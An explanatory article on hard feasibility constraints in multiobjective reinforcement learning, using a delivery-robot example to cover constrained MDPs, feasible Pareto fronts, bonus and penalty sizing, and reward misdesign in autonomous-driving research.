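# Hard feasibility constraints in multiobjective reinforcement learning

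## What makes a policy feasible, and what makes a constraint hard?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it comes to favour actions that bring higher rewards. Multiobjective reinforcement learning uses several rewards, one for each aim, such as speed, energy use or passenger comfort. These aims usually conflict, so the result is either one policy that balances them in a chosen way or a set of policies to choose from.

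A *hard constraint* is a condition that a policy must satisfy to be acceptable, and no gain on an objective can offset a violation. A *feasible policy* is one that satisfies every hard constraint.

Take a delivery robot that must reach a depot. Its operator wants low energy use and low wear on the machine, and there are four plans:

| Plan | Energy cost | Wear cost | Reaches the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
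| Staying put | 0 | 0 | No |
| Direct route | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Detour | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| Long detour | 8 | 5 | Yes |

Energy and wear are objectives, and the operator will accept more of one for less of the other. Reaching the depot is a hard constraint, so a policy that stays put is infeasible even though it has the best energy and wear figures in the table.

### Policies, returns and values

At every step the robot is in some *state*, such as a position and a battery charge, and takes an *action*, such as driving forward or waiting. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and its *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in that run.

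The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that later rewards count less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent. Chance usually affects where an episode starts and what the actions do, so a single policy can produce many different returns. Comparisons between policies therefore use the average return, or *value*. In essentially the form that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) give in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it is

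$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $H$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that can happen under $\pi$.

The underlying model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. If each step yields a vector of rewards $(r_1, \dots, r_m)$, one per objective, the model is a *multiobjective Markov decision process* (MOMDP), and each policy has a vector of values $(V_1^\pi, \dots, V_m^\pi)$. Costs are treated as negative rewards, so the direct route, which costs 4 in energy and 6 in wear, has the value vector $(-4, -6)$. The robot's figures are undiscounted.

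### Comparing policies on several objectives

A policy $\pi'$ *dominates* a policy $\pi$ if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

$$V_i^{\pi'} \ge V_i^{\pi} \text{ for all } i, \qquad V_k^{\pi'} > V_k^{\pi} \text{ for some } k.$$

The detour dominates the long detour, since 7 is less than 8 and 3 is less than 5. Neither the direct route nor the detour dominates the other, because one uses less energy and the other causes less wear. The *Pareto front* is the set of value vectors of policies that no other policy dominates.

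An operator can pick a single policy by combining the objectives into one number, which is called *scalarisation*. The simplest version is a weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i V_i^\pi$, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. (Weighting the rewards at each step is equivalent if all objectives share a discount factor.) If energy has weight $w$ and wear has weight $1-w$, the direct route has a weighted cost of $6 - 2w$ and the detour $3 + 4w$, so the direct route has the lower cost when $w > 1/2$. The long detour has a higher cost than the detour at every weight, and staying put has zero cost at every weight.

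### Priorities and penalties

A hard constraint differs from a high-priority objective, though the two are easily confused. With a priority ordering, the operator compares policies on the most important objective and looks at the next one only to break ties, so some policy always ranks first, even when someone has locked the depot. The constrained problem has no solution in that case, and the operator needs to know that. A plain ordering also sets no level that counts as good enough, so a policy that arrives in 99.9 per cent of episodes beats one that arrives in 99.8 per cent, however much more energy it uses.

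A cut-off sets the level of an objective that counts as sufficient. *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) brought this idea into reinforcement learning with the example of a hungry ass between two plates of food. While the animal eats from one plate, the food on the other may vanish. A sensible aim is to lose as few plates as possible, subject to eating enough to stay alive. Gábor and colleagues compare policies by food eaten, treat all amounts above the survival level as equal, and break ties by the number of plates lost. This is *thresholded lexicographic ordering* (TLO). If at least one policy reaches the survival level, the top-ranked policy also solves the constrained problem.

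That agreement holds for whole policies, but the two can disagree when a learning algorithm builds up values state by state. The paper was revised in 2004 because of a problem with how the original turned the constrained problem into an unconstrained one. The revised version applies the cut-off to the value of each successor state, which gives only a lower bound on the quantity being constrained. Suppose the survival level is 10 and a policy leads, with equal chances, to 5 or 15 units of food. The average is 10, which is enough, but cutting the 15 down to 10 first lowers the average to 7.5. A policy that passes this stricter test is satisfactory, but the best satisfactory policy may fail it.

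A penalty, by contrast, subtracts from the reward whenever the condition fails, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. At equal weights, the direct route and the detour each reduce the total reward by 5. Staying put is therefore still the best plan with a penalty of 4 for not arriving, but not with a penalty of 6.

Some penalties have the same effect as a hard constraint. In control theory, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers that may exceed a limit by some amount $\varepsilon \ge 0$, with a penalty of $\lambda_1 \|\varepsilon\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\varepsilon\|_2^2$. In convex problems, a sufficiently large $\lambda_1$ makes the penalty *exact*, meaning that the solution is the same as under the hard constraint whenever that constraint can be satisfied, and the controller exceeds the limit only when it cannot. Training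 a neural network policy is not a convex problem, so this guarantee does not automatically apply.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a collision in autonomous driving or a breach of voltage limits in a power system. However, it cautions that methods for enforcing hard constraints need accurate models and tend to be conservative. It describes soft constraints as appropriate for preferences, for exploration in simulation, and for violations from which the system can recover, such as going slightly too fast.

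The literature also uses "hard" for a condition that holds with certainty. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) sorts constraints into three levels: guaranteed, satisfied with probability $p$, and merely encouraged. But *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) applies "hard" to a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe region. The two senses are independent, so a 5 per cent limit on failures is a hard constraint, as defined above, if the operator rejects a policy that fails 5.1 per cent of the time, however well it performs otherwise. Whether 5 per cent is strict enough is a separate question about the form of the constraint.

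### Four forms of constraint

Wachi and colleagues list seven ways to write a safety constraint, but four forms are enough to show the main differences. Below, $c(s,a) \ge 0$ is a cost that measures harm, and $U$ is a set of unsafe states.

A *limit on expected total cost* has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d.$$

A decision process in which expected reward is maximised under limits of this kind is a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). Research on such problems is older than multiobjective reinforcement learning; Gábor and colleagues cite work from 1972. Later papers most often cite Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), a book about a single controller that minimises one cost subject to limits on others, with network delays and losses among its examples. Wachi and colleagues explain that the form is popular partly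 because the total cost has the same mathematical structure as the value, so many existing techniques still apply. However, the limit applies to an average, so harmless episodes can offset harmful ones.

A *limit on the probability of failure* counts episodes and ignores how much harm each one contains:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\left[s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le H\right] \le \delta.$$

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) stresses that limiting the probability of entering the unsafe set during an episode is not equivalent to limiting expected cost. Suppose one policy enters the unsafe set in 2 per cent of episodes and then stays there for 50 steps, while another enters it in half of all episodes for a single step. The first policy fails less often but has the higher expected number of unsafe steps, 1 compared with 0.5. The probability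 of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the undiscounted expected number below $\delta$ also keeps the failure probability below $\delta$. However, this can exclude policies that already meet the probability limit. With $\delta$ at 5 per cent, it would reject the first policy, which fails in only 2 per cent of episodes.

A *limit at every step* stops a policy from saving up its harm for one bad moment:

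$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d_t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The thresholds $d_t$ can change over time, as speed limits do along a road. If the condition is written with an expectation, it still averages across episodes, so a robot that travels at twice the permitted speed in half of its episodes and stands still in the rest meets it exactly. The stricter version requires $c(s_t,a_t) \le d_t$ with probability 1.

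A *condition on every possible trajectory* requires the set of trajectories that break the rule to have probability zero. The rule might be "never enter $U$" or "never exceed the budget". Wachi and colleagues show how to turn a budget on every trajectory into a limit at every step by tracking what remains. With a budget of 10 and 3 already used, the next step may use at most 7. They also note that requiring safety with probability 1 usually lowers reward.

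Requiring the robot to reach the depot is a condition on the whole trajectory, because no single step along the way determines whether it will arrive. More generally, a *reach-avoid condition* requires the trajectory to reach a goal set without first entering an unsafe set. Such conditions can also be written as costs. For example, suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 if it is not at the depot when the episode ends, with no other costs and no discounting. The expected total cost then equals the probability of not arriving, so a limit of zero requires arrival with probability 1.

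A limit above zero changes which plans look best. Suppose the operator tolerates failure in 10 per cent of episodes, and consider a policy that stays put with probability 0.1 at the start and otherwise takes the direct route. Its average costs are (3.6, 5.4), so it dominates the direct route and still meets the limit. The saving comes entirely from the deliveries it does not attempt. The operator in the example excludes such policies by requiring arrival on every trajectory.

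### The constrained problem and its Pareto front

Put together, the *constrained multiobjective problem* is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \left(V_1^\pi, \dots, V_m^\pi\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_j(\pi) \le 0, \quad j = 1, \dots, n,$$

where each $f_j$ measures by how much $\pi$ exceeds a limit, in whichever form the limit takes. With one objective and limits on expected total cost this is a CMDP, and with no constraints it is the ordinary multiobjective problem. The same problem arises in engineering design, where *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization via Adaptive ε-Constraints Decomposition* (2026) points out a difficulty that learners share: when the constraint functions are unknown, the search has to find the edge of the feasible region while it is also trying to improve the objectives.

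The *feasible Pareto front* is the Pareto front computed among feasible policies only. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the safe Pareto front and warns that deleting the unsafe policies from the ordinary front does not generally produce it, because a policy that no other safe policy dominates can still be dominated by an unsafe one. In the robot example, staying put is infeasible but dominates both the direct route at (4, 6) and the detour at (7, 3). Among the three plans that arrive, these two are on the feasible front, and the long detour is not, because the detour dominates it. Randomised policies fill in the line between the two points. For example, choosing between the two routes with a fair coin has an average cost of (5.5, 4.5), and the robot still arrives every time.

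Whether a policy is feasible can depend on where episodes start. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right. Moving from left to right gives a reward of −1, staying on the right gives 1, and staying on the left gives 0. The constraint is that the expected reward over a single step must be at least 0. If episodes start on the left with probability $\beta$, a policy that moves right from the left state and stays on the right has an expected reward of $1 - 2\beta$. The same policy is therefore feasible if at most half of the episodes start on the left, and infeasible otherwise.

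*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes infeasible policies from infeasible states. A policy is infeasible in a state if it fails to satisfy the constraints from there, and a state is infeasible if every policy fails. If the robot's battery holds 5 units of energy, the detour, which needs 7, is infeasible, but the direct route still works. With 3 units, no route reaches the depot, and further training cannot help. A state can be infeasible even if it meets the constraints now. In the paper's emergency-braking task, for example, a car can be clear of the obstacle but already too close to stop.

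Many guarantees require a *strictly feasible policy*, one that satisfies every constraint by some margin. The assumption that such a policy exists is called the *Slater condition*. Li and colleagues rely on this condition, and their main algorithms also need to know a strictly feasible policy in advance to rule out violations during learning. If the operator tolerates 10 per cent failures, the robot's direct route is strictly feasible because it never fails. If the limit is zero, no policy is strictly feasible, because a failure probability cannot be less than zero. No guarantee that depends on the Slater condition therefore applies when the limit is zero.

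## What happens when the constraint is left out?

If energy and wear are the delivery robot's only objectives, a multiobjective learner should return only the policy of staying put, which dominates every route. The Pareto front is then the single point (0, 0). Randomising doesn't change this, because a robot that takes the direct route in a fraction $q$ of episodes and otherwise stays put has average costs of $(4q, 6q)$, and lowering $q$ reduces both until the robot makes no deliveries.

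Better algorithms and longer training make the agent learn to stay put more reliably, because staying put is the best policy for the problem as written. Discarding every policy that fails to arrive doesn't repair the result afterwards, because it removes the only policy on the front. If the constraint is included from the start, the front consists of the direct route, the detour and the random choices between them. The front collapses to doing nothing in any problem where every objective penalizes acting and doing nothing carries no penalty.

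### When filtering works

A partial loss is harder to notice than an empty result. Suppose the robot cannot stay put but can take a shortcut across a playground, which the operator forbids. The shortcut uses 3 units of energy and causes 5 units of wear, so it dominates the direct route at (4, 6) but not the detour at (7, 3). The unconstrained front therefore contains the shortcut and the detour, and filtering leaves only the detour. The operator sees one acceptable policy and may conclude that there is no trade-off to make, although the direct route would have saved 3 units of energy. Li and colleagues warn about this loss.

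Filtering infeasible policies out of the unconstrained front can leave out some policies on the feasible front, but every policy that remains belongs there. If no policy dominates a feasible policy, then no feasible policy does either. The filtered front is complete exactly when no infeasible policy dominates a policy on the feasible front. This condition holds if every policy on the unconstrained front is feasible. If the unconstrained front contains an infeasible policy, the operator cannot tell from that front alone whether the infeasible policy dominates a policy on the feasible front.

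A feasible and an infeasible policy can have identical values on the objectives, so a learner that stores one policy per value vector may keep the infeasible one.

### Adding the constraint as another objective

The filter fails because the learner computes the front without considering the constrained quantity. The learner can fix this by adding that quantity as another objective and filtering afterwards, which preserves every value vector on the feasible front.

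To prove this, we write the constraints as $f_j(\pi) \le 0$ and add the objectives $-f_1, \dots, -f_n$ to the original $V_1, \dots, V_m$. Let $v$ be a value vector on the feasible front, and let $\pi^*$ be a policy with the smallest $\sum_j f_j$ among the feasible policies with value vector $v$. Suppose some policy $\pi'$ dominates $\pi^*$ on the longer list of objectives.

- Then $f_j(\pi') \le f_j(\pi^*) \le 0$ for every $j$, so $\pi'$ is feasible.
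- Also $V_i^{\pi'} \ge V_i^{\pi^*}$ for every $i$. None of these can be strict, because $v$ is on the feasible front, so $\pi'$ has value vector $v$ too.
- The strict improvement must therefore be in some $f_j$, which gives $\pi'$ a smaller $\sum_j f_j$ than $\pi^*$. This contradicts the choice of $\pi^*$.

So $\pi^*$ is on the larger front, and $v$ survives. (The proof assumes that a smallest sum exists. It does if there are finitely many policies, or if the model is finite and the $f_j$ limit expected total costs.)

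Recovering the feasible front means first removing the policies that break a constraint, then removing those that another remaining policy dominates on the original objectives. The second step is needed because the larger front also contains policies that are safer than the constraint requires. With a 10 per cent limit on failures, for instance, the larger front includes the direct route, which never fails, even though the policy that skips a tenth of the deliveries uses less energy and causes less wear.

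### What the larger front costs

In the robot example, the extra objective is the probability of not arriving. Let $e$, $w$ and $n$ be the average energy cost, the average wear cost and this probability. Staying put is (0, 0, 1), the direct route is (4, 6, 0) and the detour is (7, 3, 0). All three satisfy

$$e + w + 10n = 10,$$

and so does every random mixture of them. No mixture can dominate another, because it would need a lower total. The front has therefore grown from a point to a filled triangle. If the robot must always arrive, only one edge of that triangle is feasible, and every other point is a robot that sometimes stays at home. The learner spends most of its effort on policies that the operator will throw away.

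Weighted sums make this worse. With equal weights on the three objectives, staying put has a weighted cost of 1/3, compared with 10/3 for either route. If the weights are drawn uniformly from all nonnegative triples that add up to 1, the robot delivers in only 3.75 per cent of draws. Counting each missed delivery as 100 instead of 1 raises the share to about 92 per cent, so the result depends heavily on a seemingly harmless choice of units.

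Suppose the operator tolerates a 10 per cent failure rate. The best feasible policies are mixtures that stay put exactly a tenth of the time, and a weighted sum ranks them first only when staying put ties with a route. With any other weights, the robot always arrives or never does. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) describes a related difficulty, which is that methods that sample weights are very unlikely to find a front's low-dimensional faces and so cannot reconstruct such a front exactly.

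Experimental evidence suggests that searching over weights can miss good policies. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) reports an extensive grid search over reward coefficients for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper's own method, which treats reaching the goal as a constraint, outperformed the entire front that the search produced. The paper attributes the gap to the formulation of the problem, though a front of trained policies also reflects how well each run learned.

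The larger front is most useful before anyone has set the limit. *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki et al., 2022) treats the reward and the costs as separate objectives to find which preference among them meets the constraints. One of its algorithms learns a set of constraint-satisfying policies for cases where the exact constraint is not yet known. If the limit is known, learning the whole front and then discarding most of it is usually wasteful.

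*C-MORL* (2024) uses constraints to find ordinary Pareto fronts. It first trains several policies, each for a fixed preference, and then extends the front from them by maximising one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. These thresholds are search settings, so a policy on the resulting front may not meet the limits an operator cares about.

Including safety among the objectives does not make the chosen policy safe. As Li and colleagues point out, its safety depends on the preference or scalarisation. *Learning Feasible Scalarizations in Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using a Stochastic Meta-Policy* (Al Ozaibi, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated robot that travelled back and forth along a corridor with slowly moving obstacles, under a limit of two collisions per 1,000-step episode. A low-level controller learned to follow any weighting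 of goals, progress, energy and collisions, while a high-level policy picked a new weighting every five steps.

Before the researchers activated the limit, collisions frequently spiked above it. They then froze the controller and trained only the high-level policy under the constraint. Collisions settled below the limit, but the robot earned less reward for reaching goals. Since the controller was frozen, the improvement came from the choice of weights, which means the controller could already behave more safely but the earlier training had not selected for this. The study covers three runs in one environment. Because the weights changed within each episode, it does not show that any fixed weighting would have kept collisions below the limit.

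### Hypervolume counts infeasible policies

Researchers often compare fronts by *hypervolume*, the size of the region a front dominates, measured up to a reference point worse than every policy of interest. *C-MORL*, for instance, reports hypervolume on tasks with up to nine objectives. The calculation does not include a feasibility check unless researchers add one.

With a reference point of 10 for energy and 10 for wear, staying put dominates the whole square, so its hypervolume is 100. The direct route dominates a rectangle of area $6 \times 4 = 24$ and the detour one of $3 \times 7 = 21$. The rectangles overlap in an area of 12, so together the two routes score 33. Choosing randomly between them raises this to 37.5. The useless front therefore scores about three times as high as the correct one. Adding both routes to a front that already contains staying put would not change its score.

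Expected utility, which *C-MORL* also reports, has the same weakness. It is a front's best weighted value, averaged over a range of preferences, and higher is better. With weights on energy and wear drawn uniformly, staying put scores 0 and the two routes score −4.25.

Adding the constrained quantity as an objective does not fix the problem. If the reference point for the probability of not arriving is 1, a robot that always stays put scores zero. But a robot that takes the direct route half the time and otherwise stays put scores $8 \times 7 \times 0.5 = 28$, while one that always takes the direct route scores 24. It is safer to remove infeasible policies before computing the hypervolume on the original objectives.

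### Learners that stay near the start

In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a case close to the robot example. Their algorithm minimises cost subject to reaching a goal safely with probability at least $p$. In one experiment they varied $p$ on Safety Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot must reach a goal region without entering a hazard. The experiment added 10 per cent noise to the robot's actions.

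At $p = 0$, which removes the requirement, the robot barely moved, had minimal cost and very rarely reached the goal. Values of $p$ from 0.1 to 0.7 produced high success rates for a moderate extra cost. From 0.8 upwards, the cost rose sharply while the success rate hardly improved. The algorithm and the task were the same throughout, so this is fairly direct evidence that the missing requirement caused the inactivity.

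A weak requirement can have a similar effect to a missing one. So and colleagues trained a pendulum policy that takes a cost budget as input. With a small budget, the policy kept its cost low but failed to reach the upright position, while with a large budget it reached that position quickly at a high cost. They also found that PPO and other standard methods reached the goal less often when the training objective weighted cumulative cost heavily.

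Tables of average cost are easy to misread unless one also considers how often each method completes the task. On PointGoal, where a simulated robot has to reach a target, Pan and colleagues report an average cost of 73.58 for a method called Sauté and 132.57 for one called RESPO. They caution that Sauté often keeps its cost down by staying in safe but unproductive regions and failing to complete the task.

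### Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

For the delivery robot, movement only costs something. Most driving rewards pay for movement, so the failure tends to go in the opposite direction.

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return of three drives: one that goes well until a crash halfway, one in which the car stays parked, and one that reaches its destination. They added up the rewards that each published function would give, without discounting or training any policies, and filled gaps with assumptions such as a route length of 1 km.

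Seven of the nine functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. Four of the nine calculations came out as follows:

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, CARLA simulator benchmark | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, CIRL system | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
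| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA benchmark's reward gives one point per metre, so a car that drives half a kilometre before crashing earns 500 points for the distance. Total damage to the car subtracts 0.00002 points, and leaving the lane subtracts another 2. In the roundabout task, a car that has earned 625 points for its speed loses 10 if it collides.

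The intersection reward ranks staying parked above a certain crash, as it should. To see how much risk it tolerates, Knox and colleagues calculated the probability of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns:

$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p), \qquad p \approx 0.835.$$

Under this reward, driving is worthwhile even if the car crashes on nearly one trip in six. The route is only about 20 metres long, so that is one collision every 0.11 km. Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving is worthwhile if the car crashes less than once every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about 2,000 times less often than that.

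These figures describe what the rewards favour, and a trained car may behave better or worse than they suggest. All eight research teams that explained their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learned driving looked satisfactory. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned this way may suit only the setting where its designers tested it.

A measure of progress can seem sensible even when it leaves out a necessary condition. Knox and colleagues consider a reward for the proportion of the route completed. A car that always stops halfway gets the same average score as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others, but they would prefer the second for their own commutes.

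Multiobjective learning postpones this problem, because someone still has to choose among the trade-offs after training. Knox and colleagues note that many of their checks also apply to that choice. An operator who picks weights for progress, comfort and collisions can compute the same three returns before putting the policy on the road.

The treatment of safety criticised in earlier work has persisted. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) write in *Balancing Progress and Safety* that reward design for driving has received too little attention and that researchers have long treated safety only as a penalty for collisions.

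Raising that penalty to fix the problem can teach the car not to drive at all, like the robot that stays put. Early in training the car crashes often, so under a heavy penalty its current policy may score worse than not driving, and the learner may then stop exploring. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its intended value as the driving improves.

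## Can the rewards alone guarantee that the condition is met?

A designer can write the condition into the rewards, as a bonus for meeting it or a penalty for breaking it. In a deterministic task with finitely many states, where each action has only one possible outcome, a large enough bonus or penalty makes the best policy comply whenever compliance is possible. How large it must be depends on facts about the task that the designer usually doesn't know. If every policy has some chance of failing, the bonus can't guarantee success, and the best policy reduces that chance only as far as the expected gain in bonus outweighs the other rewards it gives up.

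### How large a goal bonus has to be

Suppose a robot pays a cost $c$ for every step it moves, pays nothing for waiting, and receives a bonus $B$ when it reaches a goal $T$ steps away. If it goes, its return is

$$-c\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t + \gamma^T B = -\frac{c(1-\gamma^T)}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^T B.$$

Waiting forever has a return of 0, so going to the goal pays only if

$$B > \frac{c\,(1-\gamma^T)}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^T}.$$

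Without discounting, the threshold would be $cT$. Discounting raises it because the bonus arrives after all the costs. With $c = 1$, the thresholds are roughly:

| Steps to the goal | No discounting | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 173 |
| 500 | 500 | 15,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.3 million |

A bonus that works on short trips can therefore fail on long ones, and the designer would see no sign of this on the short trips. With $B = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the best policy is to set out from 238 steps away but to stay put at 239.

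No bonus is needed if waiting and moving carry the same penalty $c$ per step and the penalties stop at the goal. Waiting forever then gives a total discounted penalty of $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is larger than the total for reaching the goal in $T$ steps, $c(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, for every finite $T$. However, the difference is only $c\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$. In the example, where the total for waiting forever is 100, the difference is about 37 when the goal is 100 steps away but only 0.66 when it is 500 steps away, so a learner with slightly inaccurate value estimates could easily miss it.

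A penalty for each time step also rewards anything that ends the episode. If the robot can crash after one step and the step penalties then stop, crashing brings a total penalty of 1, while reaching a goal 100 steps away brings a discounted total of about 63. Crashing is the best policy unless it carries an extra penalty of at least about 63.

With several objectives, the designer must also decide which reward receives the bonus. In the original delivery example, with weight $w$ on energy, the direct route loses $6-2w$ in weighted reward and the detour loses $3+4w$. If the designer adds $B$ to both rewards, delivering is better than not delivering when $B$ exceeds the smaller loss, which is 3 at $w=0$, 5 at $w=1/2$ and 4 at $w=1$. A bonus of 4 is large enough only for weights below 1/4, while any bonus above 5 is large enough at every weight. If the designer adds $B$ to the energy reward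 alone, the weighted reward rises by only $wB$. The bonus must then exceed 34 at $w=0.1$, and no bonus is large enough at $w=0$.

To know that 5 is the right threshold, the designer needs to know the cost of the best route at every weight. A designer who knows this has already largely solved the constrained problem.

### Penalties for failure

A penalty for entering a dangerous state raises the same question of how large it must be. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that a finite penalty is enough for a broad class of deterministic systems. A state can meet the constraints now and still be infeasible because every policy from it eventually fails, so they use the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever.

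The learner receives its ordinary reward, minus a penalty $p$ if it enters a failure state. The theorem assumes that failure follows within some fixed time $T_f$ once the system is outside the kernel. There is then a finite $p^*$ such that, for every $p > p^*$, all optimal policies are safe from every state in the kernel and earn as much reward as any safe policy can. The proof has three steps:

- Outside the kernel, the penalty arrives within $T_f$ steps, so it lowers the return by at least $\gamma^{T_f}p$. The rewards on the way are bounded, so a larger penalty can make these states as unattractive as necessary.
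- Inside the kernel, a safe policy never pays the penalty, so the value of these states has a lower bound that doesn't depend on $p$.
- Once $p$ is large enough, every action that leaves the kernel is worse than every action that stays. Optimal policies never leave, so they never pay the penalty, and they maximise the original reward among safe policies.

In discrete time, the penalty that the proof uses is

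$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}} - R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right].$$

Here $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward per step outside the kernel, $R_{\text{leave}}$ is the highest reward for an action that doesn't lead into the kernel, and $R_{\text{stay}}$ is the lowest reward for one that does. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe policy. The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but a smaller one may also work.

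For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $R_{\text{out}}$ and $R_{\text{leave}}$ are 1, $R_{\text{stay}}$ and $V_{\min}$ are 0, and failure can take up to 100 steps. The formula gives about 177 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 418,000 at $\gamma = 0.9$. At the lower discount factor, a failure 100 steps away hardly affects the return unless the penalty is very large.

The theorem also covers reaching a goal by a deadline. The designer includes the time in the state and counts any state where time is up and the robot is not at the depot as a failure. The kernel then consists of the positions and times from which the robot can still reach the depot by the deadline.

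#### Why the minimum penalty is hard to compute

Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the quantities in the formula are often hard to obtain. The kernel and $T_f$ depend on the dynamics, which a reinforcement learner usually doesn't know in advance. $V_{\min}$ comes from the solution to the constrained problem, and the penalty is meant to help find that solution.

The minimum penalty also changes with the reward, even when the system and its failure states stay the same. Massiani and colleagues simulated a simplified satellite that had to avoid crashing and drifting out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When the satellite received a reward of 1 at its target equilibrium and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. When it received 1 for being near the target position at any speed, the minimum was 111. A third reward was reduced for high speeds and thruster use, and the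 minimum rose to 136. In a multiobjective problem, every choice of weights gives a different reward, so a penalty large enough for one choice may be too small for another.

Both shortening and lengthening the learner's horizon can raise the minimum penalty. In another of their examples, a robot on a shelf receives a reward of −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but +1 per unit of time while falling off. Rewards $t$ units ahead are multiplied by $e^{-t/\tau}$, so a larger $\tau$ means a longer horizon. If the robot needs 5 units of time to cross the shelf and a fall lasts 1, their formula gives a minimum penalty for the impact of about 59 at $\tau = 0.2$, 4.4 at $\tau = 1$ and 5.4 at $\tau = 10$. A short horizon heavily discounts the impact, while a long one gives more weight to the negative rewards for crossing the shelf, which makes falling more attractive.

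They recommend penalising the earliest event that makes failure inevitable. Here that means penalising the robot when it leaves the shelf instead of when it hits the floor.

#### Why very large penalties hamper learning

Every penalty larger than $p^*$ also works, so a designer who doesn't know $p^*$ can in theory choose a huge one. But Massiani and colleagues warn that a huge penalty can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. In the example with a penalty of 418,000, an error of 0.1 per cent of the penalty is 418, while the rewards from an entire episode add up to at most 10. A neural network could therefore predict the returns from failures fairly accurately and still be too inaccurate to choose between two safe routes.

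The theorem doesn't cover neural networks. Its proof needs the penalty to lower values outside the kernel without affecting values inside it, but training a network on one state also changes its predictions for others. Massiani and colleagues left open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in this case. However, they cite a benchmark in which penalty methods found policies that satisfied the constraints on the Safety Gym tasks and outperformed constrained algorithms such as CPO.

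Entropy regularisation, which many algorithms use, can also weaken the guarantee. It rewards a policy for keeping its actions random so that it continues to explore. The policy therefore gives every action some probability, including actions that lead to failure. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the penalty result to this setting and proves that a large enough penalty makes the optimal policy safe to within any chosen tolerance $\delta > 0$, but not perfectly safe.

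When a penalty grows with the size of a violation, the system may still commit small violations, however large the designer makes the penalty. In *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration*, Kim, Jang and Kim (2026) consider deterministic control in continuous time, with a penalty of $1/\varepsilon$ times the distance outside the permitted region. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the optimal values converge to those of the constrained problem, but with any finite penalty the system may still leave the region.

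Suppose that cutting a corner by a depth $x$ raises the return by $x$ before penalties, and that the time spent outside the allowed region also grows with $x$, so the total penalty is $x^2/\varepsilon$. The best depth is $\varepsilon/2$, so the optimal policy violates the constraint for every $\varepsilon > 0$, but it gains only $\varepsilon/4$ by doing so. When $\varepsilon$ is small, a designer who checked only the returns would see almost no difference from the constrained solution. Massiani and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that failure is final and arrives within a fixed time. In continuous time, their assumption excludes the smooth dynamics that control engineers usually work with.

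### When success is uncertain

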